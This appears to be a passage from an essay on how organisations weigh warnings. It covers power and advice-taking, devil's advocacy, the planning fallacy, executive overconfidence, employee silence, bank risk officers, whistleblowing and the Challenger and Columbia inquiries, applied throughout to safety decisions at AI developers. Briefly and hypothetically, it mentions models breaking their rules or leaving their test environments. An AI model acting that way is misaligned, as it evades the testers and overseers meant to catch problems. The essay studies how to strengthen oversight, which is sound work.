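Better evidence on power comes from See, Morrison and colleagues (2011), in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, a paper that shares no author with the team experiments. It measures how far people change their own estimates after seeing someone else's:

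weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate).

A person who ignores the adviser scores 0, and one who adopts the adviser's figure scores 1. A score of 0.5 means averaging the two figures, which is usually sensible when neither person is clearly the better judge. If one guess is $6,000 too low and the other $4,000 too high, their average is only $1,000 too low.

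In one experiment, 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. They then wrote about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. Finally, they saw another person's estimates, which were correct to the nearest dollar. People who wrote about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who wrote about lacking power and 0.26 for those who wrote about meals. They were also more confident in their first guesses, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

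In the next experiment, 126 students estimated the tuition fees of seven universities after receiving real advice of varying quality. Students who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and those who had written about lacking it gave 0.25. The powerful group's final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, and the other group's by $8,748. If power had no effect on accuracy, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about nine times in a hundred. The direct evidence that power made people less accurate is therefore only suggestive, but the evidence that they took less advice is stronger.

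Feeling powerful has only a small practical effect on advice-taking. If an adviser's estimate is $10,000 above their own, people who feel powerless (a weight of 0.25) would raise their estimate by $2,500, and people who feel powerful (a weight of 0.19) would raise theirs by $1,900. Even the powerless group would have been more accurate if it had always averaged its own estimates with the adviser's. An AI company that replaced a domineering chief executive with a modest one would still have a chief executive who gave too little weight to other people's estimates.

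See and colleagues also surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree. Participants rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers of each participant reported whether that person took advice. The simple correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for sex, how long the coworkers had known the person, and whether they thought the person was a good leader. Coworkers also tended to describe the same people as good leaders and good listeners, perhaps partly because they liked them.

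### Appointing someone to disagree

One traditional remedy is a devil's advocate, someone assigned to attack the group's preferred plan. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986), in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, tested it on 120 MBA students. Groups that used a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, as did groups in which one half built a rival plan on opposite assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their decisions more readily and were more eager to keep working together. A company that judged its meetings by how staff felt afterwards might drop a procedure that improved its decisions.

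Schwenk's meta-analysis, *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (1990), supported part of this result. Across earlier experiments, devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on a single expert's recommendation without a critique.

A sincere dissenter may help a group more than someone assigned to play devil's advocate. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of three versions of a devil's advocate. In a related experiment, *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even prompt people to think of more arguments for the opinion they already held. People may treat the advocate's objections as a ritual to get through.

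An appointed critic has official permission to object, though, while a sincere critic at a company may be risking a promotion. Neither risks anything in a laboratory, so the comparison leaves out one of the main reasons for appointing a critic.

Before a plan starts, a leader can hold a premortem, in which the team imagines that the plan has failed badly and each person writes down why. This gives everyone permission to raise private doubts without seeming disloyal. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), where he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it.

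The experiment behind that figure supports a weaker claim. In *Back to the Future*, Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) counted and classified the explanations that people gave for events, but did not check them against what later happened. People also explained more when they treated the outcome as certain, whether it was set in the past or the future. A more direct test is *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence* by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in which 178 people reviewed a plan for handling a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did, and more than listing only its cons. That is an improvement if they had been too confident, but the experiment could not show whether they were, because nobody carried out the plan. A premortem takes a team an hour, and that is a better reason to try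 one than the evidence that it prevents failures.

### Why plans run late

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only about 30 per cent finished by the date they had predicted. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half the students finished by their own worst-case date.

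The planning fallacy is the tendency to predict that a task will take less time or money than similar past tasks took. People can make this error even when they know their earlier work ran late. When Buehler and his co-authors asked students to think aloud while making predictions, the students mostly described how the work would go and seldom mentioned past work. Recalling past projects did not correct the bias, but the bias disappeared when students also had to explain how those experiences applied to the new task. Observers predicting when someone else would finish tended to predict too late a date.

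An AI company could apply this without any knowledge of psychology. If its last four releases each took 60 per cent longer than planned, a ten-week plan for the fifth should become a sixteen-week plan unless someone can name what has changed. But every new model differs in some way, so an optimist can always find a reason to disregard the record.

Discussing a schedule in a group may make it less realistic. *Collaborative Planning and Prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) found that groups made more optimistic predictions after discussion, because discussion focused them on how they would succeed. But people don't always expect to finish too early. *From Origami to Software Development*, a review by Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012), found that they tend to underestimate the time that long tasks take and overestimate it for short ones. Cost overruns in large projects fit the finding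 on long tasks, although sponsors may also understate costs on purpose.

A modest overrun can seriously harm safety work, because testing usually comes last. Suppose a company plans 20 weeks of training and four weeks of testing before a fixed launch date. If training takes 10 per cent longer than planned, testing loses two of its four weeks. The safety team then has to ask for a later launch, even though the training team caused the overrun.

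### Careers, shares and rivals

Nobody in these experiments had a job to lose. See and colleagues gave some of their students $7 and others course credit, and a leader's authority in the murder mystery came from a name badge and lasted for a 30-minute discussion. If people defer to a stranger with a badge, they will probably defer more to someone who sets their pay. But colleagues who have worked together for years know, as strangers don't, which of them is careful and which exaggerates, and they may think to ask the quiet specialist what she found. A company could therefore lose either more or less information than the groups in these experiments did.

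The murder mystery participants also had unusually simple financial incentives. They could earn a bonus if their team did well, so they gained nothing by withholding a clue. An AI researcher with a large shareholding may lose money if her warning delays a launch, and so may the colleagues who have to decide whether to believe her. Experimenters can pay people to finish quickly, but they can't offer them a financial stake as large as hers.

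The experiments also had no rival team that could win by acting first. Competition gives a company a reason to hurry, and it changes what an announced date means. A student who predicted 34 days was telling a researcher what he expected. A chief executive who promises a model in March may privately expect it in June, and may be trying to reassure investors, hurry his staff or worry a competitor. If the model arrives in June, an outsider cannot tell from the two dates alone whether the executive was overconfident.

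## Studies of executives, employees and risk officers in firms

An announced date may reflect what a chief executive wants others to believe, so economists have looked for overconfidence in what executives do with their own money. They and other researchers have also surveyed finance chiefs, compared budgets with final bills, interviewed employees about what they kept to themselves, and compared banks with and without powerful risk officers. The people in these studies have real careers and money at stake, but researchers can't assign chief executives to companies at random, so each finding has several possible explanations.

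### Executives who hold their options too long

Large American companies pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which usually give them ten years to buy company shares at a fixed price. Suppose a chief executive has options to buy shares at $100 and the shares now trade at $140. She could take the $40 profit on each share and invest it elsewhere. An ordinary investor has good reasons to wait because he can spread or hedge his risk, but she can't sell her options or bet against the company's shares, and her salary, reputation and most of her wealth already depend on the same firm. She should therefore cash in early if she dislikes risk, so if she keeps waiting, she presumably expects the price to go on rising.

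Malmendier and Tate (2007), in *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, turned this reasoning into a measure of overconfidence and applied it to 394 large American firms between 1980 and 1994. They classed chief executives as overconfident if they ever held an option into its final year even though the shares were worth at least 40 per cent more than the exercise price. For the median option held this long, the share price was 253 per cent above the exercise price.

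The overconfident executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of the 662 years the researchers observed, or 16 per cent. The others did so in 343 of 3,249 years, or 11 per cent. The odds of an acquisition were therefore 65 per cent higher for the overconfident group. The difference persisted when the researchers compared executives who had run the same firm at different times. At Colgate-Palmolive, for example, one chief executive never held an option into its final year and bought no companies in four years. His successor held some options into their final year and made four acquisitions in eleven years.

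When one of the overconfident executives announced a deal, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90 per cent relative to the market over the three days around the announcement, compared with 0.12 per cent for other executives' deals.

Malmendier and Tate found that, on average, executives who held their options gained nothing by waiting, compared with cashing in a year earlier and buying a fund that tracked the stock market. They would have done better by cashing in two to five years earlier. This suggests that they weren't holding the options because of good news that investors didn't know. A taste for risk could explain both the options and the acquisitions, but not why these executives preferred to pay for acquisitions in cash, as they might if they thought the market undervalued their shares. Empire-building would not easily explain the options, because an executive who knew that his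 deals were bad would want less of his own money in the company.

These executives may simply have been less able, which is harder to rule out. Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina (2020), in *What Is CEO Overconfidence?*, examined the measure using four-hour interviews that a consulting firm had held with candidates for management jobs. Of the 67 candidates who later ran public companies, nine met the options test for overconfidence. Those nine had scored lower on general ability, listening and openness to criticism. The interviews usually took place before they became chief executives, so the power of the top job can't explain the difference. If the result holds in larger samples, the executives who most need warnings are also the worst at listening to them. However, nine people are too few to settle the matter, and the interviewers never rated overconfidence directly.

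The options measure is also imprecise. *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015) rebuilt it for later years from two databases that should have produced the same results. Both versions classed about 40 per cent of chief executives as overconfident, but the correlation between them was only 0.56. The measure would work even less well for the founder of a private AI company, who may keep shares because they are hard to sell or because they carry votes.

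### Ranges that are too narrow

Asking executives for a range separates excessive certainty from excessive optimism. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey reported on ten years of quarterly surveys, answered mostly by the finance chiefs of American companies. Each respondent predicted the stock market's return over the next year. They also gave a low figure and a high figure, and they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below the first and a one-in-ten chance of exceeding the second. If their ranges were well calibrated, the actual return would have landed between the two figures 80 per cent of the time.

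Across more than 13,300 forecasts, the actual return fell within the forecast range only 36.3 per cent of the time. The average range covered 14.5 percentage points, while the middle 80 per cent of past yearly returns covered 42.2. Only 3.4 per cent of respondents gave a range that wide.

This evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests. The surveys covered only a decade, so all 13,300 forecasts depended on about ten separate years of returns, including the crash of 2008. A few extraordinary years could make even sensible ranges look bad, though even in the calmest quarters the ranges contained the actual return only 59 per cent of the time. Only 5 to 8 per cent of the people surveyed typically replied, and they may have been unusually confident.

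Ben-David and colleagues asked finance chiefs to forecast returns on their own firms' projects as well as on the stock market. The ranges they gave were too narrow in both cases, and those most overconfident about the market tended to be overconfident about their own projects. The project forecasts matter because predicting the market is not a finance chief's job, and neither the respondents' pay nor their reputation depended on their market forecasts. Companies invested more in the years after an overconfident finance chief took over, although the researchers could not establish that the new finance chief caused the increase.

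*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual finance chiefs through 14,800 forecasts. Their forecasts of returns were not systematically optimistic or pessimistic, but the ranges they gave were far too narrow. After a result fell outside their range, they widened the next one, though not enough to correct the problem.

An AI company could easily run this test on itself. Before each release, the research head could give a range that has, in his or her view, an 80 per cent chance of containing the number of serious faults users will report in the first month. After twenty releases, about sixteen results should have fallen inside their ranges. If only seven had, the chief executive would know how much to discount the next confident estimate, even if the research head's predictions were right on average. The test works only for faults that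 users can detect and that occur often enough for counting them to be informative.

### When confidence pays

Overconfidence in chief executives may have benefits as well as harms. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, found that between 1993 and 2003 overconfident chief executives invested more in innovation, and their firms obtained more patents and more citations to those patents. Their firms also obtained more patents and citations for the same research spending, so higher research budgets did not explain the difference. This advantage appeared only in innovative industries. In an earlier version of the research, Hirshleifer and colleagues also found that these firms' share prices were more volatile, but that their sales and profitability were no lower.

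Confident chief executives may be linked to more patents because innovative firms hire confident people. The link held when the researchers left out executives who had only recently joined their firms. This makes it less likely that the link comes from firms that were already about to produce many patents hiring confident chief executives. It does not rule out a lasting match between adventurous firms and adventurous leaders.

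An executive's overconfidence can plausibly improve a firm's research and spoil its acquisitions. Most managers may take less risk in research than shareholders would like, in which case some overconfidence brings them closer to the right amount. But an overconfident executive who buys another company may also overestimate how well he can run it. By this reasoning, an overconfident leader could make better choices of research projects for a frontier AI developer but misjudge whether it can control the results.

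Two reviews that pool earlier research support the favourable view. *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained* (Burkhard, Siren and colleagues, 2023) combined 199 studies and found that companies with overconfident chief executives performed better on average, partly because those executives took more strategic risks. *CEO overconfidence and firm performance* (Miao, Coombs and colleagues, 2023) also found a positive link, which was stronger in cultures that tolerate uncertainty and accept less inequality of power. But both reviews measure performance by the company's own results. If a risky release earned a developer $2 billion and caused other people $10 billion in uncompensated losses, it would count as a success in such studies.

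After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act and new stock exchange rules forced many companies to make their boards more independent of management. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and Nanda (2015), in *Restraining Overconfident CEOs through Improved Governance*, found that overconfident chief executives then invested less and took less risk, while their firms' operating performance and market value improved. Firms with overconfident leaders that already met the new requirements did not change in this way, so a general shift in the economy probably does not explain the results. The reforms also tightened financial controls, however, which may explain part of these changes.

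Lawsuits may restrain leaders too. *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions*, by Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues, reports that investors sue companies with overconfident executives more often, and that those executives appear to behave more moderately afterwards. Investors bring these suits after they have lost money, so a developer could learn from one only after the harm has happened.

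### Projects that cost more than promised

Cost forecasts for large public projects are easier to check than a chief executive's confidence, because both the budget and the final cost are recorded. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared budgeted and actual costs for 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than planned. The average overrun was 28 per cent, and 45 per cent for rail. Forecasts had not improved in 70 years.

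Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning scholar, distinguishes honest optimism about costs from deliberate understatement, in which a promoter submits a figure he knows is too low because a realistic one would lose the contract or the government's approval. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors blamed deliberate understatement for most of the underestimation they found. They argued that honest forecasters would guess too high about as often as too low, and would learn from 70 years of mistakes.

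That argument is weaker than it looks, because the students who underestimated how long their theses would take had nobody to deceive, and experience did not reliably cure the error. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013) offered another innocent explanation in *Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls*. If a government funds the projects that look cheapest for what they provide, it will tend to pick ones whose costs were underestimated, like the leader who chose the fastest-looking of five plans. Some overruns also come from later decisions to build something bigger.

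Private documents could help show whether a low forecast is honest or promotional. If a company's internal schedule gives a later launch date than its chief executive announces, the optimism is at least partly promotional. If the two dates match, the chief executive probably believes the forecast. Historical data may persuade an honest optimist to change the plan, but a promoter will look for reasons why the data don't apply. A promoter is more likely to change if he loses money or authority when his forecasts fail.

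Flyvbjerg's remedy for honest optimism is to forecast from the record of similar projects, a method known as reference class forecasting. The planner collects finished projects of the same kind, works out how far each exceeded its estimate, and adds a margin to the new estimate based on how much risk of an overrun the organisation will accept. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British transport ministry in 2004, rail planners add 40 per cent to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57 per cent for an 80 per cent chance.

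An AI company could apply the same method to its schedule. Suppose that, of its last ten releases, five took up to 40 per cent longer than planned, three took 50 to 80 per cent longer, and two took at least twice as long. For a release planned to take ten weeks, the company would then need to allow about 14 weeks for an even chance of finishing on time and 18 weeks for an 80 per cent chance. Leaders who use this calculation have to state how much risk of lateness they accept, whereas they can set a single launch date without doing so.

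The average cost overrun can badly misrepresent a project's risk. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011), in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, examined 1,471 computing projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 per cent. But one project in six overran by 200 per cent on average. Those projects alone would add about 33 percentage points to the average, so the rest must have come in slightly under budget on average. A manager who had seen only ordinary projects would have learned almost nothing about the risk of a large overrun.

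This problem is worse for safety decisions at a frontier developer. Leaders can look up how many earlier models needed new safeguards after launch, or how often testers underestimated a model's abilities. But they have no record of disasters caused by models more capable than any yet built. They also have to decide which past cases are similar enough to count.

### What employees keep from their bosses

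Good forecasts are of little use if the people with bad news don't pass it on. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees about times when they had a concern at work and didn't raise it. Eighty-five per cent recalled at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with their superiors. The issues included a colleague's or boss's poor performance, flawed procedures and unfair treatment. The employees most often said they feared being seen as troublemakers or complainers, which could damage relationships they valued. Others thought speaking up would be useless.

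The 85 per cent figure counts everyone who withheld at least one concern, even someone who reported nineteen others, so it does not measure the share of concerns that employees hide. The interviewers also couldn't check whether the concerns were justified or whether the bosses would have reacted badly. Still, the answers suggest that employees can withhold warnings even when the company has not threatened anyone. Rules against dismissal and demotion do little for an employee who mainly fears becoming unpopular.

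Fear of this kind may come from general beliefs about work rather than from anything the present boss has done. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, drew on interviews with nearly 200 people at a multinational technology company, followed by surveys of other working adults. They identified five assumptions that many people bring to work:

- The boss helped create the current plan or feels attached to it, so criticism of the plan will sound like criticism of the boss.
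- An employee should not raise a problem without solid data or a solution.
- Nobody should go over the boss's head.
- Nobody should surprise or embarrass the boss in front of others.
- People who speak up damage their careers.

Employees who held these beliefs more strongly reported staying silent more often, even after the researchers controlled for other likely causes. However, both measures came from the same people, and someone who had kept quiet might have adopted the beliefs afterwards to justify their silence.

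Several of these rules are good manners in ordinary office life but work badly for safety, where early evidence of a danger is often thin and the person who finds it may not know how to fix it. Hanna's three worrying cases in 400 would not have counted as solid data. If she learned the rules in an earlier job, she might not speak up even to a friendly chief executive who never punished anyone. He would have to contradict the rules openly, for instance by asking for half-formed doubts and telling staff when they may bypass their managers.

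Amy Edmondson is best known for her work on psychological safety, the shared belief that a team's members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without being humiliated or punished. She came to the idea through her study *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), which compared drug errors across eight hospital units. She had expected well-led units to make fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. The most plausible explanation was that nurses in these units were less afraid to report errors, so the hospitals found more of them.

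Eight units is a small sample, so Edmondson tested the idea on 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999) found that teams whose members felt safe were more likely to ask for help, discuss errors and seek feedback, and that teams that did these things performed better. Edmondson measured the feeling and the behaviour at about the same time, so success may have made some teams feel safe. A team can also be comfortable because nobody expects much of it. Psychological safety also does not make a chief executive act on what the team finds.

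Edmondson's hospital result is a reason not to judge AI companies by the number of problems they report. If one developer logs 80 cases of models breaking their rules and another logs ten, the first may have worse models, or its testers may look harder and feel free to record what they find. To tell which, an outsider would need to know how many tasks each company had checked and whether its testers suffered for reporting bad results.

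### Powerful risk officers at banks

A bank's chief risk officer has a job much like that of an AI company's head of safety. Colleagues earn money from activities that the risk officer wants to limit, and the feared loss is so rare that they can call the precautions excessive for years. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) examines whether the officer's power makes a difference at large American banks.

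The index used public information about each bank. It covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer belonged to the senior executive team and was among its five best-paid members, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience. Pay served as a sign of the officer's standing, since a bank is unlikely to give a large salary to someone whose advice it plans to ignore.

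During the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks that had scored higher beforehand had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns. They also had lower tail risk, measured by the average fall in a bank's shares on its worst trading days. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year predicted lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious board might both appoint a powerful risk officer and refuse reckless loans, in which case the officer would deserve little of the credit. The order of events makes it less likely that banks strengthened their controls only after becoming safer, but a cautious culture could still have led to both. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) found that banks did better in the crisis if the risk officer reported directly to the board rather than to the chief executive. This supports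 the idea that independence matters, although a cautious board could have chosen this arrangement too.

Risk officers at banks have advantages that safety teams at AI developers lack. They can express most dangers in money, use decades of data on loans that went bad, and set unambiguous limits for traders. Government supervisors can also inspect the bank and order it to change. A safety team may have to warn of a danger that has never occurred, using tests that the head of research considers unrealistic. A bank's shareholders bear part of its losses, which is why share prices could serve as a measure of risk. The worst harm from an AI model, however, could fall almost entirely on people outside the company.

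The bank evidence can guide which questions to ask about a developer, such as whether the head of safety is a senior executive, earns about as much as the head of research, and can reach the board without the chief executive's permission. It can't be used to predict how much harm a developer would avoid by giving its head of safety that rank, pay and access.

### Who exposes wrongdoing

When internal controls fail to catch fraud, others may expose it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases that came to light through people outside top management, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. Journalists and industry regulators were also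 important.

In 82 per cent of the cases that named the employee who exposed the fraud, that person alleged that the company had fired them, forced them out or substantially changed their job. Financial rewards encouraged employees to come forward. Employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds in health care, where the law often lets them share what the government recovers, but only 14 per cent in other industries. The reward need not explain the whole gap, because health care frauds may also be easier for ordinary staff to see.

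These cases exclude frauds that nobody discovered and problems that a company fixed after an employee spoke to a manager, so they can't show how often speaking up works or how often companies punish it. Fraud also differs from most disputes over AI safety because a document, such as a false invoice, can prove that someone broke the law. An employee who thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing serious harm has no comparable document, and an honest colleague may put the chance at 1 per cent.

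Many outsiders have reasons to look for trouble at a listed company. It publishes audited accounts, analysts question its managers, and short sellers profit when its share price falls. A private AI developer has fewer such observers, so outsiders depend more on its staff to learn about problems. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, investors will examine their finances more closely, but they may still miss a dangerous training run that does not affect revenue.

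Most employees who report a problem start inside the company. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal hotlines and websites of more than 1,000 listed American firms. Companies whose staff made more reports went on to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. One explanation is that managers learned of problems early enough to fix them. Another is that well-run companies both encourage reports and break fewer rules. All the firms used the same hotline provider, so the data don't allow a comparison between companies with and without a hotline.

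Either explanation gives a board reason to worry if a developer with thousands of employees receives no internal safety reports in a year. The board could compare that record with what staff say in anonymous surveys and when they leave, and check what happened to the last person who used the reporting channel. Setting a target for the number of reports would be a mistake, because managers could meet it by encouraging staff to report trivial faults.

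## Accident inquiries: Challenger, Columbia, the 737 MAX and the Titan

Hotline statistics only count employees' reports, whereas accident investigators can trace a single report to the person who had to decide, because they obtain the memos and question the people involved. Official inquiries into the loss of two space shuttles, two airliners and a submersible all found that someone had raised a relevant concern in time.

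### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed the joints with rubber rings called O-rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work.

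The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces how a warning from Thiokol's engineers failed to stop the launch. The afternoon before the launch, the engineers learned that the temperature at the site would be below freezing. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at about 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had leaked past two of them. The engineers feared that colder O-rings would seal the joint too slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

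That evening they held a telephone conference with NASA managers in Alabama and Florida and recommended against launching below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for Marshall, rejected their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's team asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice-president then told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launch.

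Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind, testifying that "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Normally Thiokol had to convince NASA that its boosters were safe, but that evening the burden of proof had moved to those who wanted to wait. This matters most when evidence is limited. An engineer who puts the chance of disaster at 10 per cent can prove neither that a launch is safe nor that it will fail, so whichever side has to supply the proof will lose. Boisjoly said he couldn't quantify his concern when NASA's managers asked him to.

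Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's space flight office, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, did not hear about the dispute before the launch. Mulloy telephoned Aldrich at about 11.30 that night to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the O-rings. He testified that he considered them a matter for his own level of management, and that Thiokol's new recommendation had resolved it. Moore and Aldrich went ahead believing that the boosters had no outstanding problem.

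This warning failed at two of the five steps a warning must pass. Thiokol's managers heard it but gave it too little weight, and Marshall's managers did not pass it to the people in charge of the launch, so Moore had no chance to overrule anyone. Thiokol's managers appear to have overruled their engineers, and Boisjoly accepted that managers may decide against an engineer's advice. The commission took a harsher view, concluding that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to please a major customer.

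For a year, warnings about the O-rings had lost detail as they moved up through NASA. After the coldest flight until then, in January 1985, an 18-page briefing at Marshall warned that low temperatures made leaks more likely. The Rogers Commission found that Marshall cut this to a one-page chart for NASA's top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. Nobody invited a safety specialist to the telephone conference. The headquarters engineer responsible for safety across NASA had a staff of 20. The Commission calculated that one of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent a tenth, together about a third of one full-time job.

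### The flights that came back undamaged

The engineers had stronger evidence than they presented. In the telephone conference, participants compared only flights with damaged O-rings. Because one of those flights had taken off at 75°F, temperature seemed not to matter. The Rogers Commission added the flights that had returned without damage. All four flights with O-rings at 63°F or below had suffered damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If damage had occurred on seven of the 24 flights at random, the chance that those seven would include the four coldest would have been about 1 in 300.

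That figure somewhat overstates the pattern, because the investigators knew what to look for and could choose the temperature that divided warm from cold after seeing the results. Still, the calculation needed only records that NASA and Thiokol already had. An AI company could miss a pattern in the same way by studying only the tests in which a model misbehaved. Ten cases of a model leaving its test environment may seem to have nothing in common until someone counts the similar tests that ended without trouble.

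### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates from people at NASA of the chance that a flight would end in disaster. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while managers gave figures as low as 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose one. The shuttles eventually flew 135 missions, of which two ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68.

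The engineers also disagreed with each other. For the main engines alone, engineers at Marshall estimated a 1 in 300 chance of failure, while those at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, estimated 1 in 10,000. An outside consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. A leader who trusted engineers over managers would still have had to decide which engineers to believe.

The shuttle's first 24 flights, all completed safely, were only slightly better evidence for the managers' estimate of the risk than for the engineers'. If the chance of disaster was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, NASA had a 79 per cent chance of completing all 24 safely (0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79). If it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated, a clean record was almost certain.

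Managers also found the damage reassuring. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through the radius of an O-ring. Tests suggested that a ring could lose three times as much before it failed, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. The designers had not intended the beam to crack at all, so the crack is evidence that they misunderstood something, and nobody knows how far the next one will go.

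He found a healthier attitude among the people who checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group tested each new version as a suspicious customer would, and investigated any error it found as a serious failure of the earlier checks. It had found only about six such errors in all the shuttle's programming. Some managers had recently proposed cutting the tests as an unnecessary expense, apparently because the tests so rarely found anything.

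### How damage became acceptable

The commission thought NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risks because they had got away with it before. Many people went further and assumed that NASA's managers had knowingly risked the astronauts' lives to keep to a schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find the same when she began her research, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. After years in the archives, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a mistake and not misconduct.

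Vaughan called what she found the normalisation of deviance, which means coming to treat a repeated warning sign as acceptable because no disaster has yet followed. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (Vaughan, 1998) explains how it happened. Engineers expected a new, reusable spacecraft to come back with some damage, and most flights had no trouble with the boosters. When an O-ring did burn, they found what looked like a local cause, fixed it, and calculated that the joint could tolerate that much damage. The next flights went well. Each decision relied on the one before, so the amount of damage they considered normal grew without anyone choosing to take a large risk.

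People higher up could have stopped this, but they depended on the booster team for information. The shuttle had about 60 million parts, and senior officials could challenge only what the teams showed them. Holding the discussion by telephone the night before the launch added to the confusion. NASA staff in Alabama and Florida didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected after the private discussion, and the engineers didn't know that people at the other sites had expected NASA to call off the launch. By Vaughan's account, all but one of the engineers ended the call expecting more damage to the boosters, but not a catastrophe.

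Vaughan disagrees with the Rogers Commission partly about whether anyone broke the rules. She says that nobody did, and that following procedure carefully reassured the managers. But the commission cited a NASA document that required project offices to tell the next level of management about any "launch constraint", a formal safety reason not to fly. Mulloy had placed one on the boosters in July 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row, and officials outside Marshall did not know. NASA's rules on reporting problems were scattered across many documents, and a change in 1983 had removed much of what projects had to report. Managers could therefore have sincerely believed that they were following the rules while breaking one.

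The two accounts suggest different remedies. Punishing managers could deter others if the managers had knowingly gambled, but it would do little if they had come to see the damage as normal, because their replacements would probably have learned to see it the same way. The schedule matters in both accounts, because a long pause to understand the joint would have kept NASA from making flights it had promised. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which ran its own inquiry in 1986, accepted that Congress and the White House had helped to create the pressure to keep to the schedule.

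### Columbia and the missing photographs

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The crew spent 16 days in space before the damaged wing failed on re-entry, and all seven died. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, which the US military could probably have taken from the ground or from orbit.

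Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team studying the impact, sent his request for pictures through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked who had a formal requirement for the pictures, found no one, and ended the effort. She believed that foam could not seriously endanger the shuttle, and that little could be done for the crew if it had. Rocha wrote an email describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it.

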